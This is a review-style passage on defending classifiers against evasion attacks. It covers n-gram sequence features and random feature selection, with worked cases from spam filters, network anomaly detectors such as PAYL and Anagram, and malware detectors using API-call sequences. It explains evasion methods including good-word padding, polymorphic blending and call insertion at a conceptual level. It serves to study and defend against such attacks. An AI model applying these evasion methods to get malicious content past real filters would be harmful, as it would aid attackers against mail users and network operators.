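# Sequence features and random feature selection as defences against classifier evasion

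## Evasion, features and the two defences

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to assign each input to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. Mail providers, antivirus companies, network operators and developers of language models use classifiers to screen for harmful inputs, and the people who send those inputs have an incentive to find out what gets through. An evasion attack is a change to an input, made while the trained classifier is in use, that gets the input past the classifier and still lets it do what the attacker wants. Two defences aim to make such changes harder to find. One bases the decision on sequences of items, so the attacker has to get whole runs right, not just single items. The other randomly selects which properties of the input count towards the decision, so the attacker cannot tell what to change.

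### A spam filter and a way past it

A simple spam filter might give every word a weight and block a message when the weights add up to more than 3 (the numbers here are invented). The word "pills" has a weight of 2.0, "cheap" 1.5, "buy" 0.8 and "now" 0.2. A message with all four scores 4.5, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds three words that mostly occur in ordinary mail: "meeting" (−0.7), "attached" (−0.6) and "thanks" (−0.5). The score falls to 2.7, and the filter lets the message through with its advertisement intact.

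The presence of each word is a feature here, a measured property of the input that the classifier uses to make its decision. The filter's detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. A filter that flags 950 of 1,000 spam messages and 10 of 1,000 legitimate ones has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates. At a threshold of 2.5, the filter would catch the padded message but also flag every harmless message that scores between 2.5 and 3, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, measured the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, a common choice in security work.

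Real filters of this kind get their weights from data. A naive Bayes filter treats words as independent of one another within each class and gives each word the weight log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)). A word twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam gets about −0.7. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained such a filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages from before May 2004. They also trained a maximum entropy filter, which sums weights too but fits them directly to predict the class. They set the false positive rate at 10%, partly because users had mislabelled some of the mail, and measured how many words an attacker had to add to get half of the blocked spam past each filter. That number depended heavily on what they let the attacker do.

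### What limits an attacker

Spammers can add almost any padding to a message, but programs are easier to break. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (Park and Yener, 2020) notes that changing a single byte in the code section of an executable can alter a function's arguments or produce bad instructions, and the file may no longer work. Malware authors can avoid this problem by adding code that never executes. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, notes that some features can then only increase, because the attacker can add occurrences of an instruction but not remove them.

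In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) list four conditions that a usable edit must meet. The attacker must be able to make it automatically, the edited object must still behave as required, the object must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the edit must survive any cleaning before classification. For example, a defender who first strips unreachable code removes any padding made of it. Even an attacker who works out which feature values would pass may have no obvious way to build a working file that has them. One edit tends to change several features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes side-effect features, and sequence features produce a great many of them.

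Attackers are also limited by what they know about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, "black-box" for one with little or none, and "gray-box" for everything between, such as an attacker who knows the features but not the trained weights. Biggio and Roli argue that even black-box attackers must have some idea of what kind of features the classifier uses, or they could not choose edits that affect its output. They also argue that such attackers can often train a substitute classifier on similar data and craft attacks against that.

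An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and plans for it. Tests without such an attacker can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack evaded a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files for only 0.025% of the samples, but the attack was suited to linear classifiers. Once an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers was available, Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

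A query is an input that the attacker submits to the classifier to see its output, which may be a numerical score or only a label. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) cites evidence that many malware authors upload their programs to scanning sites such as VirusTotal and keep modifying them until no scanner flags them. According to NIST, recent attack methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

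Lowd and Meek's attack uses only the filter's labels to find words that help spam get through. The attacker starts with one message that passes and one that the filter blocks, and changes words one at a time until two versions differ by a single word but only one is blocked. The blocked version is then just over the spam threshold. The attacker adds each dictionary word to it in turn, and any word that makes the filter pass the message is a "good" word. A longer procedure finds the strongest good words by testing them against spammy words.

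| How the attacker finds the words | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maximum entropy: words needed (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Public word lists, no access to the filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but an attacker who could query the filters needed far fewer words to get spam past it, because it put large weights on some words. Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, frequent retraining. Retraining restored both filters to roughly their old performance, but this was measured against word lists that the retraining data already contained.

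### Sequences as features

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive items that the classifier treats as one feature. The items can be bytes, words or system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), and n is called the order. The string ABCDEFG contains seven 1-grams, which are its letters, and five 3-grams: ABC, BCD, CDE, DEF and EFG. A higher-order pattern is a feature that depends on several items together, and the simplest kind is an n-gram with n greater than 1.

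A sequence of T items has T − n + 1 n-grams, because a window of length n can start at any position from 1 to T − n + 1. An item far enough from both ends lies in n of these windows, once in each position from first to nth, so replacing it changes n n-grams. If X replaces D in the string above, BCD, CDE and DEF become BCX, CXE and XEF.

Inserting a new item between C and D breaks only the n − 1 windows that span the gap and creates n windows that contain the new item. Inserting X, for example, removes BCD and CDE and adds BCX, CXD and XDE. The net gain is one n-gram because the sequence is one item longer.

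Geneticists use the same arithmetic to compare DNA sequences. *Going From Molecules to Genomic Variations to Scientific Discovery* (2022) gives the general bound that E edits can affect at most nE n-grams, so at least T − n + 1 − nE remain. The proof in *Estimating Sequence Similarity from Read Sets for Clustering Next-Generation Sequencing data* (2017) has the same counts for 3-grams, where an insertion removes two and adds three, and a substitution replaces three. These are worst cases. Adjacent edits share windows, so k adjacent replacements change n + k − 1 n-grams rather than kn. Adding material at the end breaks no existing n-grams.

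Whether sequence features help the defender depends on what the classifier treats as suspicious. If it searches for n-grams typical of known attacks, the attacker benefits from the fragility of sequences, because inserting one junk item can destroy n − 1 incriminating n-grams, and more at higher orders. If the classifier instead flags n-grams that never occur in normal data, as the network detector Anagram does, each inserted item must fit its neighbours on both sides well enough to produce n familiar n-grams, which is much harder than choosing one familiar item.

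A filter with learned weights falls somewhere in between. It has no weight for an n-gram that was absent from its training data, so odd combinations at the edge of the padding don't affect the message's score, and a whole paragraph copied from ordinary mail adds good phrases as easily as good words. Making a malicious input resemble normal ones in this way is called mimicry. Sequence features do little against it when the attacker can paste in long stretches of genuine material.

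### Random selection

The other defence keeps the same features but makes it uncertain which ones the classifier uses. Its three forms rest on different assumptions.

In a fixed secret selection, the defender chooses features or parts of the input at random once, uses the same choice for every decision and relies on keeping it secret. Suppose the spam filter always counts its four spam words but keeps each other word with probability one half. The spammer's three added words must all count for the message to pass, which now happens with probability 1/8. But the spammer can easily add more words. With twelve at −0.6 each, any three that count are enough, and the chance of at least three is about 98%. The spammer can also use queries to learn the selection. Because it never changes, the word-by-word test described above finds exactly the words it includes.

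Fresh selection means that the defender draws new features or detectors for each decision, so an attacker who knows the whole pool may still be unable to predict the draw. Yang and Chen illustrate this with three small decision trees (chains of yes-or-no tests on features) for spam. A spammer has to change one feature to pass one particular tree, and two features to pass a majority of the three. If the filter draws two trees and passes the message only when both accept it, some pairs require three changes. Part of that gain comes from the stricter rule, which harmless messages must also satisfy, rather than from the randomness.

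Fresh selection is weak against repeated attempts. If a message passes on a fifth of the draws, a spammer who sends 1,000 copies gets about 200 through, which may be enough. An intruder is much worse off if a single failed attempt exposes them. Inconsistent answers also don't hide the classifier for long. Lowd and Meek considered filters that answer wrongly at random and concluded that an attacker could average out the noise by sending more test messages.

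A vote over selections classifies the same input using many random selections of features and takes the majority decision. Most selections must miss the changed features and still contain enough evidence to decide correctly, but the selections need not be secret or unpredictable. With 1,000 features and selections of 50, each feature appears in about 5% of the selections, so five changed features can affect at most about 25% of them. If 90% of the selections flagged the original input, at least 65% still flag the altered one. Such counts can support a certificate, which is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the decision on a given input.

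A common way to build such a vote is the random subspace method, which trains each member of an ensemble (a group of classifiers that decide together) on its own random subset of the features. However, the members can still rely on the same few features, which makes the ensemble less redundant than it looks. Yang and Chen trained a random forest of 100 decision trees on a spam data set with 57 features. A random forest draws a new subset of features at every branching point of a tree, so strong features have many chances to be chosen. Nine of the 57 appeared in at least 80% of the trees, so changing those nine affects nearly every tree.

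Sequence features and random selection also affect each other. When a detector raises an alarm on unfamiliar n-grams, a clumsy insertion of one item creates up to n of them. If it creates n, and each has an independent 20% chance of being in the selection, the detector misses them all with probability 0.8 to the power n, which is 80% for single items but 33% for 5-grams. When classifiers vote, however, using n-grams can hurt the defender. Replacing one item can change 2n n-gram counts, lowering n and raising n, so it affects more of the voters than it would if the features were single items.

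### What the defences cost

Accuracy on unmodified inputs is the first thing to check, because leaving out features discards evidence. Leaving them out can also weaken security. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that shrinking a spam filter's dictionary may preserve its ordinary accuracy while reducing the number of words an attacker has to change. Combining several classifiers does not necessarily solve the problem, and Biggio and Roli warn that a badly combined ensemble can be easier to evade than a single model. In 2017 they still considered it an open question how well randomisation prevents an attacker from learning a usable substitute for the classifier.

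False positives matter most where harmless inputs vastly outnumber attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a system that handles a million harmless messages a day produces 10,000 false alarms. High-order n-grams raise the rate if there is little training data. There are 256 possible single bytes, 65,536 pairs and almost 17 million triples, so a modest sample of normal traffic will lack many harmless triples, and a detector that treats unseen sequences as suspicious will flag them. Storing the n-gram counts also takes memory, and voting over 100 random feature selections can require 100 classifications for every input.

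Variance between random draws is easier to overlook, because published averages tend to hide it. Suppose the spam filter keeps each of its words, now including the four spam words, with probability one half. In a quarter of draws it loses both "pills" and "cheap", so the original message scores at most 1.0 and passes without any attack. A vote evens out such bad draws and fresh selection spreads them over many decisions, but a defender with a fixed secret selection uses the same draw for every decision.

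## Network anomaly detection: from single bytes to byte sequences

Data crosses a network in packets, and a packet's payload is the content it delivers to a program, such as a web server. An anomaly detector learns what normal payloads look like at one site and raises an alarm when a new payload differs too much from them. It doesn't need examples of attacks, so it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but an attack that looks normal enough will get through. PAYL and Anagram, two detectors from Columbia University, differ mainly in whether they define normal payloads by single bytes, as PAYL does, or by sequences of bytes.

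### PAYL and byte frequencies

*Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (Wang and Stolfo, 2004) introduced PAYL, which describes normal traffic by the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values. For each value, it learns the average share of a payload that the value makes up and how much that share varies between payloads (the standard deviation). It keeps separate profiles for each port (the number that identifies a service, such as 80 for web traffic) and each payload length, because long payloads are more likely to contain images or programs. It merges the profiles of neighbouring lengths if they are similar.

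PAYL scores a new payload by its distance from the matching profile:

distance = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / (σᵢ + α)

Here xᵢ is the share of byte value i in the new payload, yᵢ is its average share in training and σᵢ is its standard deviation. The sum runs over all 256 byte values, and the small constant α, which Wang and Stolfo set to 0.001, prevents division by zero. Suppose the letter "e" normally makes up 8% of a payload, with a standard deviation of 2%. If it makes up 14% of a new payload, it adds about 3 to the distance. A byte value that never occurred in training has a standard deviation of zero, so if it makes up 5% of the new payload, it adds 50. PAYL raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

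Wang and Stolfo tested PAYL on the DARPA 1999 data set, a public collection of simulated network traffic. With the false positive rate below 1% on each port, PAYL detected 57 of the 97 attacks visible in the payloads it examined. It did much better on web traffic, in one case detecting nearly 100% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Normal traffic also changes over time. When Wang and Stolfo trained PAYL on August 2003 traffic to their department's web server, it flagged 1.3% of the packets from September, compared with 0.09% when they trained it on the September traffic. Many of the extra alarms came from PDF files that students uploaded with their applications.

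### Why padding defeated PAYL

Wang and Stolfo expected PAYL to resist mimicry, because an attacker would have to watch a site's traffic for a long time to learn its normal byte frequencies. In 2006, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues showed in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* that brief observation was enough. They assumed that the attacker had taken over a computer that regularly communicates with the target and could see the packets between the two. The byte profile the attacker built from these packets stabilised after 8 to 14 of them, depending on packet length.

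PAYL's distance doesn't depend on the order of the bytes, so an attacker can put the attack code in one part of a packet and fill the rest with whatever bytes are underrepresented, until the byte frequencies match the normal profile. The amount of padding needed depends on the byte that the code overuses most. If a byte makes up 10% of the code but only 2% of normal traffic, the packet has to be five times as long as the code. Fogla and colleagues therefore re-encoded the code in common bytes before padding it, and spread it over several packets to leave more room for padding in each.

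PAYL caught every version of the attack made with CLET, an existing tool that adds padding but doesn't re-encode the code as blending does. The blended versions evaded PAYL, even when its threshold was so strict that 10% of normal packets raised an alarm. At that setting, the blended attack needed only five packets of 730 bytes.

Fogla and colleagues also tested a version of PAYL that compares the frequencies of byte pairs. This version gave higher scores to the blended attacks, but also to normal traffic. For packets of 1,460 bytes, the threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate rose from 82 to 531. Byte pairs were only marginally better than single bytes at detecting the attacks, and their profiles took up far more memory.

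### Recording which sequences occur

*Anagram*, published the same year by Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, kept the idea of using sequences but stopped measuring their frequencies. A payload of 1,460 bytes contains 1,456 5-grams, but there are 256⁵ possible 5-grams, or about 1.1 trillion, so no realistic amount of traffic is enough to estimate how often each one normally occurs. Many of those that do occur are still too rare for a good estimate. In 90 hours of traffic to Columbia's computer science web servers, 20% of the distinct 3-grams appeared only once, as did 33% of the 5-grams and 39% of the 7-grams.

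Anagram only records whether an n-gram occurred in training. It then scores a packet by the proportion of its n-grams that are new:

score = number of n-grams not seen in training / total number of n-grams

Suppose the training data consists of two web addresses, "/staff/list" and "/staff/news", and the detector uses 3-grams. The address "/staff/exec" has 11 characters and so nine 3-grams. Five of them (/st, sta, taf, aff and ff/) occur in the training data. The other four (f/e, /ex, exe and xec) are new, which gives a score of 4/9, or 0.44. With single characters, only "x" and "c" are new, and the score is 2/11, or 0.18. With 5-grams, four of the seven are new, and the score is 4/7, or 0.57.

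If the attacker adds a normal address to the end, making "/staff/exec/staff/list", the string has 20 3-grams. The two that span the join, ec/ and c/s, are also new. The score falls to 6/20, or 0.30, so padding still helps the attacker.

Anagram stores the training n-grams in a Bloom filter, an array of bits that all start at 0. To store an n-gram, it uses several hash functions to convert the n-gram into positions in the array, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it checks the positions that the same functions produce. If any of those bits is 0, the n-gram was never stored. If they are all 1, it probably was, although other n-grams may have set the same bits. Anagram can therefore mistake a new n-gram for a familiar one but never the reverse, and such mistakes always lower a packet's score.

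An array of 2²⁴ bits takes up 2 MB. Wang and colleagues estimate its capacity as 2²⁴ divided by the number of hash functions, which is about 5.6 million n-grams for three functions. But with that many stored, about 63% of the bits would be 1, and a new n-gram would have a 25% chance (0.63³) of being mistaken for a stored one. The array must hold far fewer n-grams to work well. Wang and colleagues' models took up about 8 MB each.

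Ignoring frequencies makes Anagram sensitive to contaminated training data. If a single attack packet gets into the training set, all its n-grams count as normal. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second Bloom filter for n-grams known to be bad. They took these from about 500 virus samples and from the rules of Snort, a widely used program that searches traffic for known attacks, and removed any that also appeared in 24 hours of clean traffic.

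During training, Anagram ignores n-grams that are in the known-bad filter and discards the whole packet if more than 5% of its n-grams are in the filter. During detection, a new n-gram that is also in the filter counts five times as much as other new ones.

### Detection results and the choice of n

For their main test, Wang and colleagues trained Anagram on 90 hours of 2006 traffic to a server hosting personal web pages, and tested it on another 72 hours. They added six real attacks, including the worms CodeRed and CodeRed II and an attack on the phpBB forum software. An attack counted as detected if at least 80% of its packets raised an alarm. They then measured the false positive rates of Anagram and of a detector that compares n-gram frequencies, each at the threshold where it caught all six attacks.

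| n | False positive rate, comparing frequencies | False positive rate, Anagram |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.4% | 0.021% |
| 4 | 0.186% | 0.014% |
| 5 | 0.089% | 0.006% |
| 6 | 0.134% | 0.007% |
| 7 | 0.308% | 0.009% |
| 8 | 0.415% | 0.009% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the 30.4% to the forum attack, whose 3-grams were too common in normal traffic to stand out. With 5-grams, Anagram's false positive rate was 14 times lower than the frequency detector's. A rate of 0.01% meant about one false alarm an hour on this server. The known-bad filter reduced the rates further.

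Anagram did better with 5-grams and 6-grams than with shorter or longer n-grams. There are so few possible 3-grams that attacks share most of theirs with normal traffic, and more training doesn't help. With 7-grams, there was too little training data. So many of them appeared only once in 90 hours that many other harmless ones were probably still missing from the model.

Defenders can estimate when a model has trained for long enough by tracking how often new n-grams appear in normal traffic and waiting until that rate is low and stable. In the Columbia data, the false positive rate stopped falling significantly after about four days. With much more training it eventually rose again, even though Wang and colleagues had filtered out all known attacks. They attribute the rise to noise in the training data.

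The threshold in this test depended on knowing all six attacks in advance, but a defender has to choose a threshold before the next attack arrives. Six attacks are also a small sample, and none of them was an attempt to evade Anagram.

### Padding with normal sequences

Wang and colleagues then adapted the blending attack that had defeated PAYL. Matching byte frequencies does not work against Anagram, because bytes in a random order produce new n-grams, so Wang and colleagues instead padded the packets with long web addresses from the target site, which consist almost entirely of familiar n-grams.

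The most heavily padded packets had room for 1,191 bytes of padding out of 1,460. The remaining 269 bytes, or 18%, had to hold the exploit, the encrypted attack code and the instructions for decrypting it. Anagram still detected every version of the attack, because at least 15–20% of the n-grams in the packets belonged to code and looked abnormal. Detecting them all required a lower threshold, which raised the false positive rate to about 0.1% in the worst case. That is about 16 times the rate for 5-grams in the main test, or about ten false alarms an hour. The known-bad filter didn't help, because encryption had removed any recognisable n-grams from the attack code.

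This was a harder test than the first, but Wang and colleagues adapted only the padding. They didn't try to encode the encrypted code in familiar n-grams, which a determined attacker would try next. They argue that such an attacker would also have to guess which n the detector uses. That uncertainty protects the detector less than it seems to, because any 5-gram inside a familiar 8-gram is also familiar. An attacker who plans for the largest plausible n is therefore also prepared for the smaller ones.

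Anagram's model is also easier to copy than a set of frequencies in one respect. To pad an attack, the attacker needs only enough text that is certain to be in the model, and a site's public pages are an obvious source. Wang and colleagues proposed scoring randomly chosen parts of each packet separately to make the padding harder to place.

They also considered an extreme case in which the attacker puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data. To be sure of catching this, the detector would have to raise an alarm at almost any nonzero score, and they put the false positive rate at 10–25% of all packets. Even this threshold relies on each packet containing at least one new n-gram, so no threshold would catch an attacker who could avoid new n-grams altogether.

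### Sending flagged traffic to a slower server

Wang and colleagues argue that a false positive rate of 10–25%, which would normally make a detector useless, can be acceptable depending on what happens after an alarm. Instead of blocking a flagged request, the site could send it to a "shadow server", a copy of the real server with extra software that monitors programs for signs of an attack as they run. The shadow server answers harmless requests as usual, only more slowly. Its verdicts can also provide new training data, so that Anagram stops flagging the same harmless n-grams.

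The cost is a longer average response time, which they calculate as:

l′ = l × (1 − fp) + l × os × fp

Here l is the normal response time, fp is the false positive rate and os is the shadow server's response time relative to that of an ordinary server. For a server with 20% overhead, os is 1.2, and the formula simplifies to l′ = l × (1 + 0.2 × fp). By Wang and colleagues' formula, a false positive rate of 10% causes an average delay of 2%, and a rate of 5% causes a delay of 1%, but they state that a rate of about 10% would keep the average delay to 1%.

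The idea still works despite the mistake, since false positive rates of 10–25% would add only 2–5% to the average response time. The monitoring overhead matters much more. Wang and colleagues cite one monitoring tool that adds at least 20% and another, STEM, that adds 200% when it monitors a whole application. With STEM, keeping the average delay to 1% would require a false positive rate of no more than 0.5%, and a rate of 10–25% would make the average response 20–50% slower. The defence also depends on the shadow server detecting the attack, because Anagram only chooses which requests that server sees. Wang and colleagues had not yet built the combined system.

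### McPAD and Spectrogram

Other detectors capture some of the order of the bytes without storing every n-gram. Fogla and colleagues suggested counting pairs of bytes a set distance apart as a countermeasure to their own attack. In the string ABCDE, the pairs with one byte between them are A-C, B-D and C-E. There are 65,536 possible pairs at any given distance, so a detector that uses ten distances needs 655,360 counts, compared with 1.1 trillion for all possible 5-grams.

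McPAD, which Perdisci and colleagues published in 2009, uses pairs of bytes a set distance apart as features. According to slides from a Stanford course, it groups features to reduce their number, builds a model for each distance and combines the results, for example by averaging or majority vote. When the two bytes are adjacent, the features are the same as those in the pair-based version of PAYL. The other distances add information about longer sequences, but only indirectly. For example, when one byte is skipped, ABC and AXC both produce the pair AC.

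Fogla and colleagues also proposed choosing the distances at random and keeping them secret. An attacker would have to guess the distances, and if the detector used several, the packet would have to match the normal frequencies for all of them at once. The researchers reported promising preliminary results but left a thorough analysis for later. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of distances.

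Spectrogram examines only web requests. In *Spectrogram*, Song, Keromytis and Stolfo argue that Anagram's exact record of past n-grams becomes less effective when legitimate input changes constantly, as it does on interactive websites. Their detector uses Markov chains, which give each character a probability that depends on the characters before it. A string that never occurred in training can still get a high probability if it resembles normal input. Spectrogram combines several chains in a mixture model to cover different kinds of requests.

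Spectrogram also reduces the opportunities for padding. It reassembles the packets of a request and examines only the arguments, which are the names and values that the request passes to a script on the server. In a request that ends in "paperID=302", for example, it examines the name "paperID" and the value "302". An attacker therefore gains nothing by spreading the attack over many packets or by adding normal text to parts of the request that the script ignores. Anagram, which scored packets one at a time in the padding test, was vulnerable to both tricks.

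Song and colleagues report that Spectrogram detected 97% of attacks for all but one type, in tests where each attack sample was unique. The exception was a type that doesn't need to contain any malicious code. Spectrogram is less general than Anagram because it has to parse web requests, while Anagram can process any stream of bytes.

### How hard it is to blend sequences

An attack that contains only familiar n-grams would defeat Anagram at any threshold. Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, studied how hard it is to construct attacks that match a normal profile as closely as possible. They represent the detector as a network of states. For 3-grams, each state is a pair of bytes, and a familiar 3-gram such as "sta" allows a step from "st" to "ta". A packet looks completely normal if it follows an unbroken path through these states. For a frequency-based detector,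 each step also has a probability, which the packet should match. The attacker has to encode the attack code so that both the result and its decoding key follow such a path.

Fogla and Lee prove that finding the best match is NP-complete in general, even with very simple encodings. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. This seems at first to give the defender a strong guarantee.

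The hardness proof guarantees very little in practice, because it concerns the worst case and the best possible match. An attacker only needs a score below the threshold, and can try different attacks and encodings until one works. Fogla and Lee show that an attacker can find near-optimal solutions by translating the problem into standard forms for which good general-purpose solvers exist. They also give a simpler method that starts with one encoding and improves it step by step. Fogla (2007), in *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of Intrusion Detection Systems*, likewise concludes that the optimal attack is hard to compute but that approximation algorithms can generate working ones.

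The attacker can also save computing time by accepting a larger attack. Fogla and colleagues describe an encoding that avoids all unfamiliar byte pairs but makes the attack much larger. Larger attacks need more packets, and an unusual amount of traffic may attract attention.

Fogla and Lee tested their methods on PAYL with single bytes and byte pairs, so it is unclear how well the methods would work against Anagram's 5-grams. Longer n-grams leave fewer familiar ways to continue at each step, which probably makes the encoded attack even longer. That would be a real obstacle for an attacker with limited space, but the NP-completeness result adds little to this argument about size.

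### Which part of Anagram detects the attacks

Wang and colleagues presented the known-bad filter as an addition to a detector that recognises unfamiliar sequences. In *Micro-Signatures*, a NIST publication, Harang and Mell rebuilt Anagram with 5-grams and compared it with a detector that uses only the known-bad filter. They call the filter's n-grams micro-signatures because each is a tiny piece of a known attack and the detector looks for many of them together.

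They used 769,838 web requests that a working server received in 24 hours, of which 605 were known attacks. They also generated 393,814 malicious web requests with security testing tools, and trained the known-bad filter for the web tests on 10,000 of these. In addition, they tested three million requests to the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses.

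Harang and Mell compared the detectors using ROC curves, which plot the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. A perfect detector has an area of 1 under its curve, and random guessing gives 0.5. The full version of Anagram never beat the known-bad filter by more than 0.0028 in area, and on the Domain Name System data it did very slightly worse. Harang and Mell conclude that the known-bad filter provides the vast majority of the detection capability.

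The area under the curve understates the practical difference, because it covers false positive rates from 0 to 100% and network detectors have to operate near 0. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the full version detected about 73 more of the 605 real web attacks than the known-bad filter alone, a difference of 12 percentage points. With no false positives, the known-bad filter detected 3 percentage points more than the full version.

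The way the researchers identified the attacks also favours known-bad n-grams. They found the 605 real attacks through signature-based analysis, so any attack without a known signature would have counted as normal traffic. In the test with generated attacks, the training and test examples came from the same set of tools. Neither test shows how the two parts of Anagram compare on completely new attacks.

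Harang and Mell also did not test attackers who try to evade detection. Against such attackers, the known-bad filter is the weaker part of the detector. It did not help detect the encrypted worm in the padding test at Columbia, where all the detections came from unfamiliar n-grams. An attacker can also dilute known-bad n-grams with normal text, because the detector divides their number by the length of the packet. Counting them without dividing prevents this, but when Harang and Mell tried it, the detector performed worse on ordinary attacks.

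## Malware classifiers built on byte and API-call sequences

A malware detector can read a program's bytes before the program runs or record its calls to the operating system while it runs. Both methods produce a sequence that the detector can split into n-grams. Inserting an item into this sequence can help a detector that, like Anagram, looks for unfamiliar n-grams, but hinder one that looks for n-grams typical of malware.

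### Sequences of system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) proposed detecting intrusions from the order of a program's system calls. They monitored privileged programs, which can do more damage than ordinary ones and behave more predictably. Their detector learns which calls follow which within a short window and ignores the calls' arguments and timing.

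In Forrest and colleagues' example, a normal run consists of the calls open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap and close, and the detector looks up to three calls ahead. It records which calls follow each call at each distance, such as read one place after open and mmap two places after open. A new run differs only in its fourth call, which is open instead of mmap. That call belongs to six pairs, four of which never occurred in the normal run. A run of L calls with a lookahead of k has k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, which is 18 here, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

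To learn the normal behaviour of the mail program sendmail, Forrest and colleagues sent 112 test messages that covered as many normal variations as possible. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls, the database of normal behaviour contained only about 1,500 pairs of calls. Other programs, such as ls and ftp, had mismatch rates of roughly 5–32% against this database. The method also detected several common attacks on sendmail and on the printing program lpr.

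The same group later switched from pairs to whole sequences in a program called stide. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) studied why windows of six calls had worked well for it. Stide can detect an attack only if its window is at least as long as the shortest sequence in the attack that never occurs in normal runs. Suppose normal runs contain "open, read, write" and "read, write, close", but never "open, read, write, close". Stide would miss that four-call sequence with a window of three but detect it with a window of four. The right length therefore depends on the attack, and there is no particular reason to use six on other data.

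Longer windows catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, measured this on a name server, using 21 days of system calls for training and 12 for testing.

| Window length | False alarms per day, whole sequences | False alarms per day, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 6 | 9.07 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 34.24 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 135.35 | 2.65 |
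| 32 | 1,534.08 | 7.11 |

The pair detector raises fewer false alarms because it accepts new combinations of pairs seen in training. With a window of six, the whole-sequence detector accepted only the 958 sequences it had seen in training, while the pair detector accepted about 9.4 million. Inoue and Somayaji acknowledge that this also gives an attacker more sequences to choose from. In 2002, Tan and colleagues, and then Wagner and Soto, published working mimicry attacks against system-call detectors.

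### One insertion, two detectors

Programs also make API calls, which are requests to functions in the operating system or its libraries. Suppose a piece of ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for their return, makes six API calls for each file: find, open, read, encrypt, write, delete. (The names and all the numbers in this example are invented.) These calls form four 3-grams:

- find, open, read
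- open, read, encrypt
- read, encrypt, write
- encrypt, write, delete

The attacker inserts a harmless call that reads the clock between encrypt and write. This removes the last two 3-grams and creates three new ones: "read, encrypt, clock", "encrypt, clock, write" and "clock, write, delete".

An anomaly detector has been trained on a backup program that makes the calls find, open, read, encrypt, write, close. Its score is the share of 3-grams that are new to it. Before the edit, only "encrypt, write, delete" is new, so the score is 1/4, or 25%. After the edit, all three 3-grams containing the clock call are new, and the score rises to 3/5, or 60%. A more careful attacker would imitate the backup program by inserting close between write and delete. The detector has already seen "encrypt, write, close", but "write, close, delete" is new, so the score falls only to 1/5, or 20%.

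A classifier trained on earlier ransomware gives a weight of 0.5 to the 3-gram "open, read, encrypt", 1.0 to "read, encrypt, write" and 1.5 to "encrypt, write, delete". It flags any program that scores at least 2.0. The sequence "open, read, encrypt, write, delete" scores 3.0. Inserting a clock call between "encrypt" and "write" leaves only the first of those 3-grams intact, so the program scores 0.5 and is not flagged. The new 3-grams add nothing to the score because they did not appear in the training data.

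Longer n-grams make this classifier more vulnerable to the inserted call. The original sequence has two 5-grams, and the clock call breaks both. But a classifier that uses single calls loses no evidence, because the six original calls are still there.

### The case for single calls

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-supervised Classification for Dynamic Android Malware Detection*, used single API calls instead of n-grams because they warned that an attacker could break n-gram patterns by injecting calls. They described single calls as a robust way to prevent this, but acknowledged that n-grams might separate malware from harmless apps better. They ran each Android app for ten minutes in an emulator (a simulated phone) while a tool clicked through the app's screens. They monitored 160 of more than 50,000 possible API calls and recorded only whether each one occurred.

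Chen and colleagues argued this point but did not test it. They did not inject calls into any app or build an n-gram version of their classifier for comparison. Their experiments measured how well five classifiers detected new malware. In ordinary tests on 55,994 apps, accuracy ranged from 90.0% to 98.8%. On 12,185 other malicious apps that behaved much like those in the training data, two classifiers detected about 90%, but the one with the highest accuracy in the ordinary tests detected none. On 11,986 apps from a malware family that was missing from the training data, the best detection rate was 55.3%. Both sets contained different programs rather than altered versions of malware that the classifiers had caught, so the results don't show whether single calls resist injection.

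The argument is correct about broken patterns, but it leaves out padding, in which a malicious app also makes calls that are common in harmless apps. A classifier that has learned to count those calls in an app's favour will give the app a lower score. Chen and colleagues probably limited this by choosing 160 calls that matter for security, such as those that send text messages or read contacts, so a call that reads the clock might not be counted. But the same filter would help an n-gram detector. If the detector discards unmonitored calls before forming the n-grams, the attacker has to insert a monitored call to break a pattern.

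### Padding with benign n-grams

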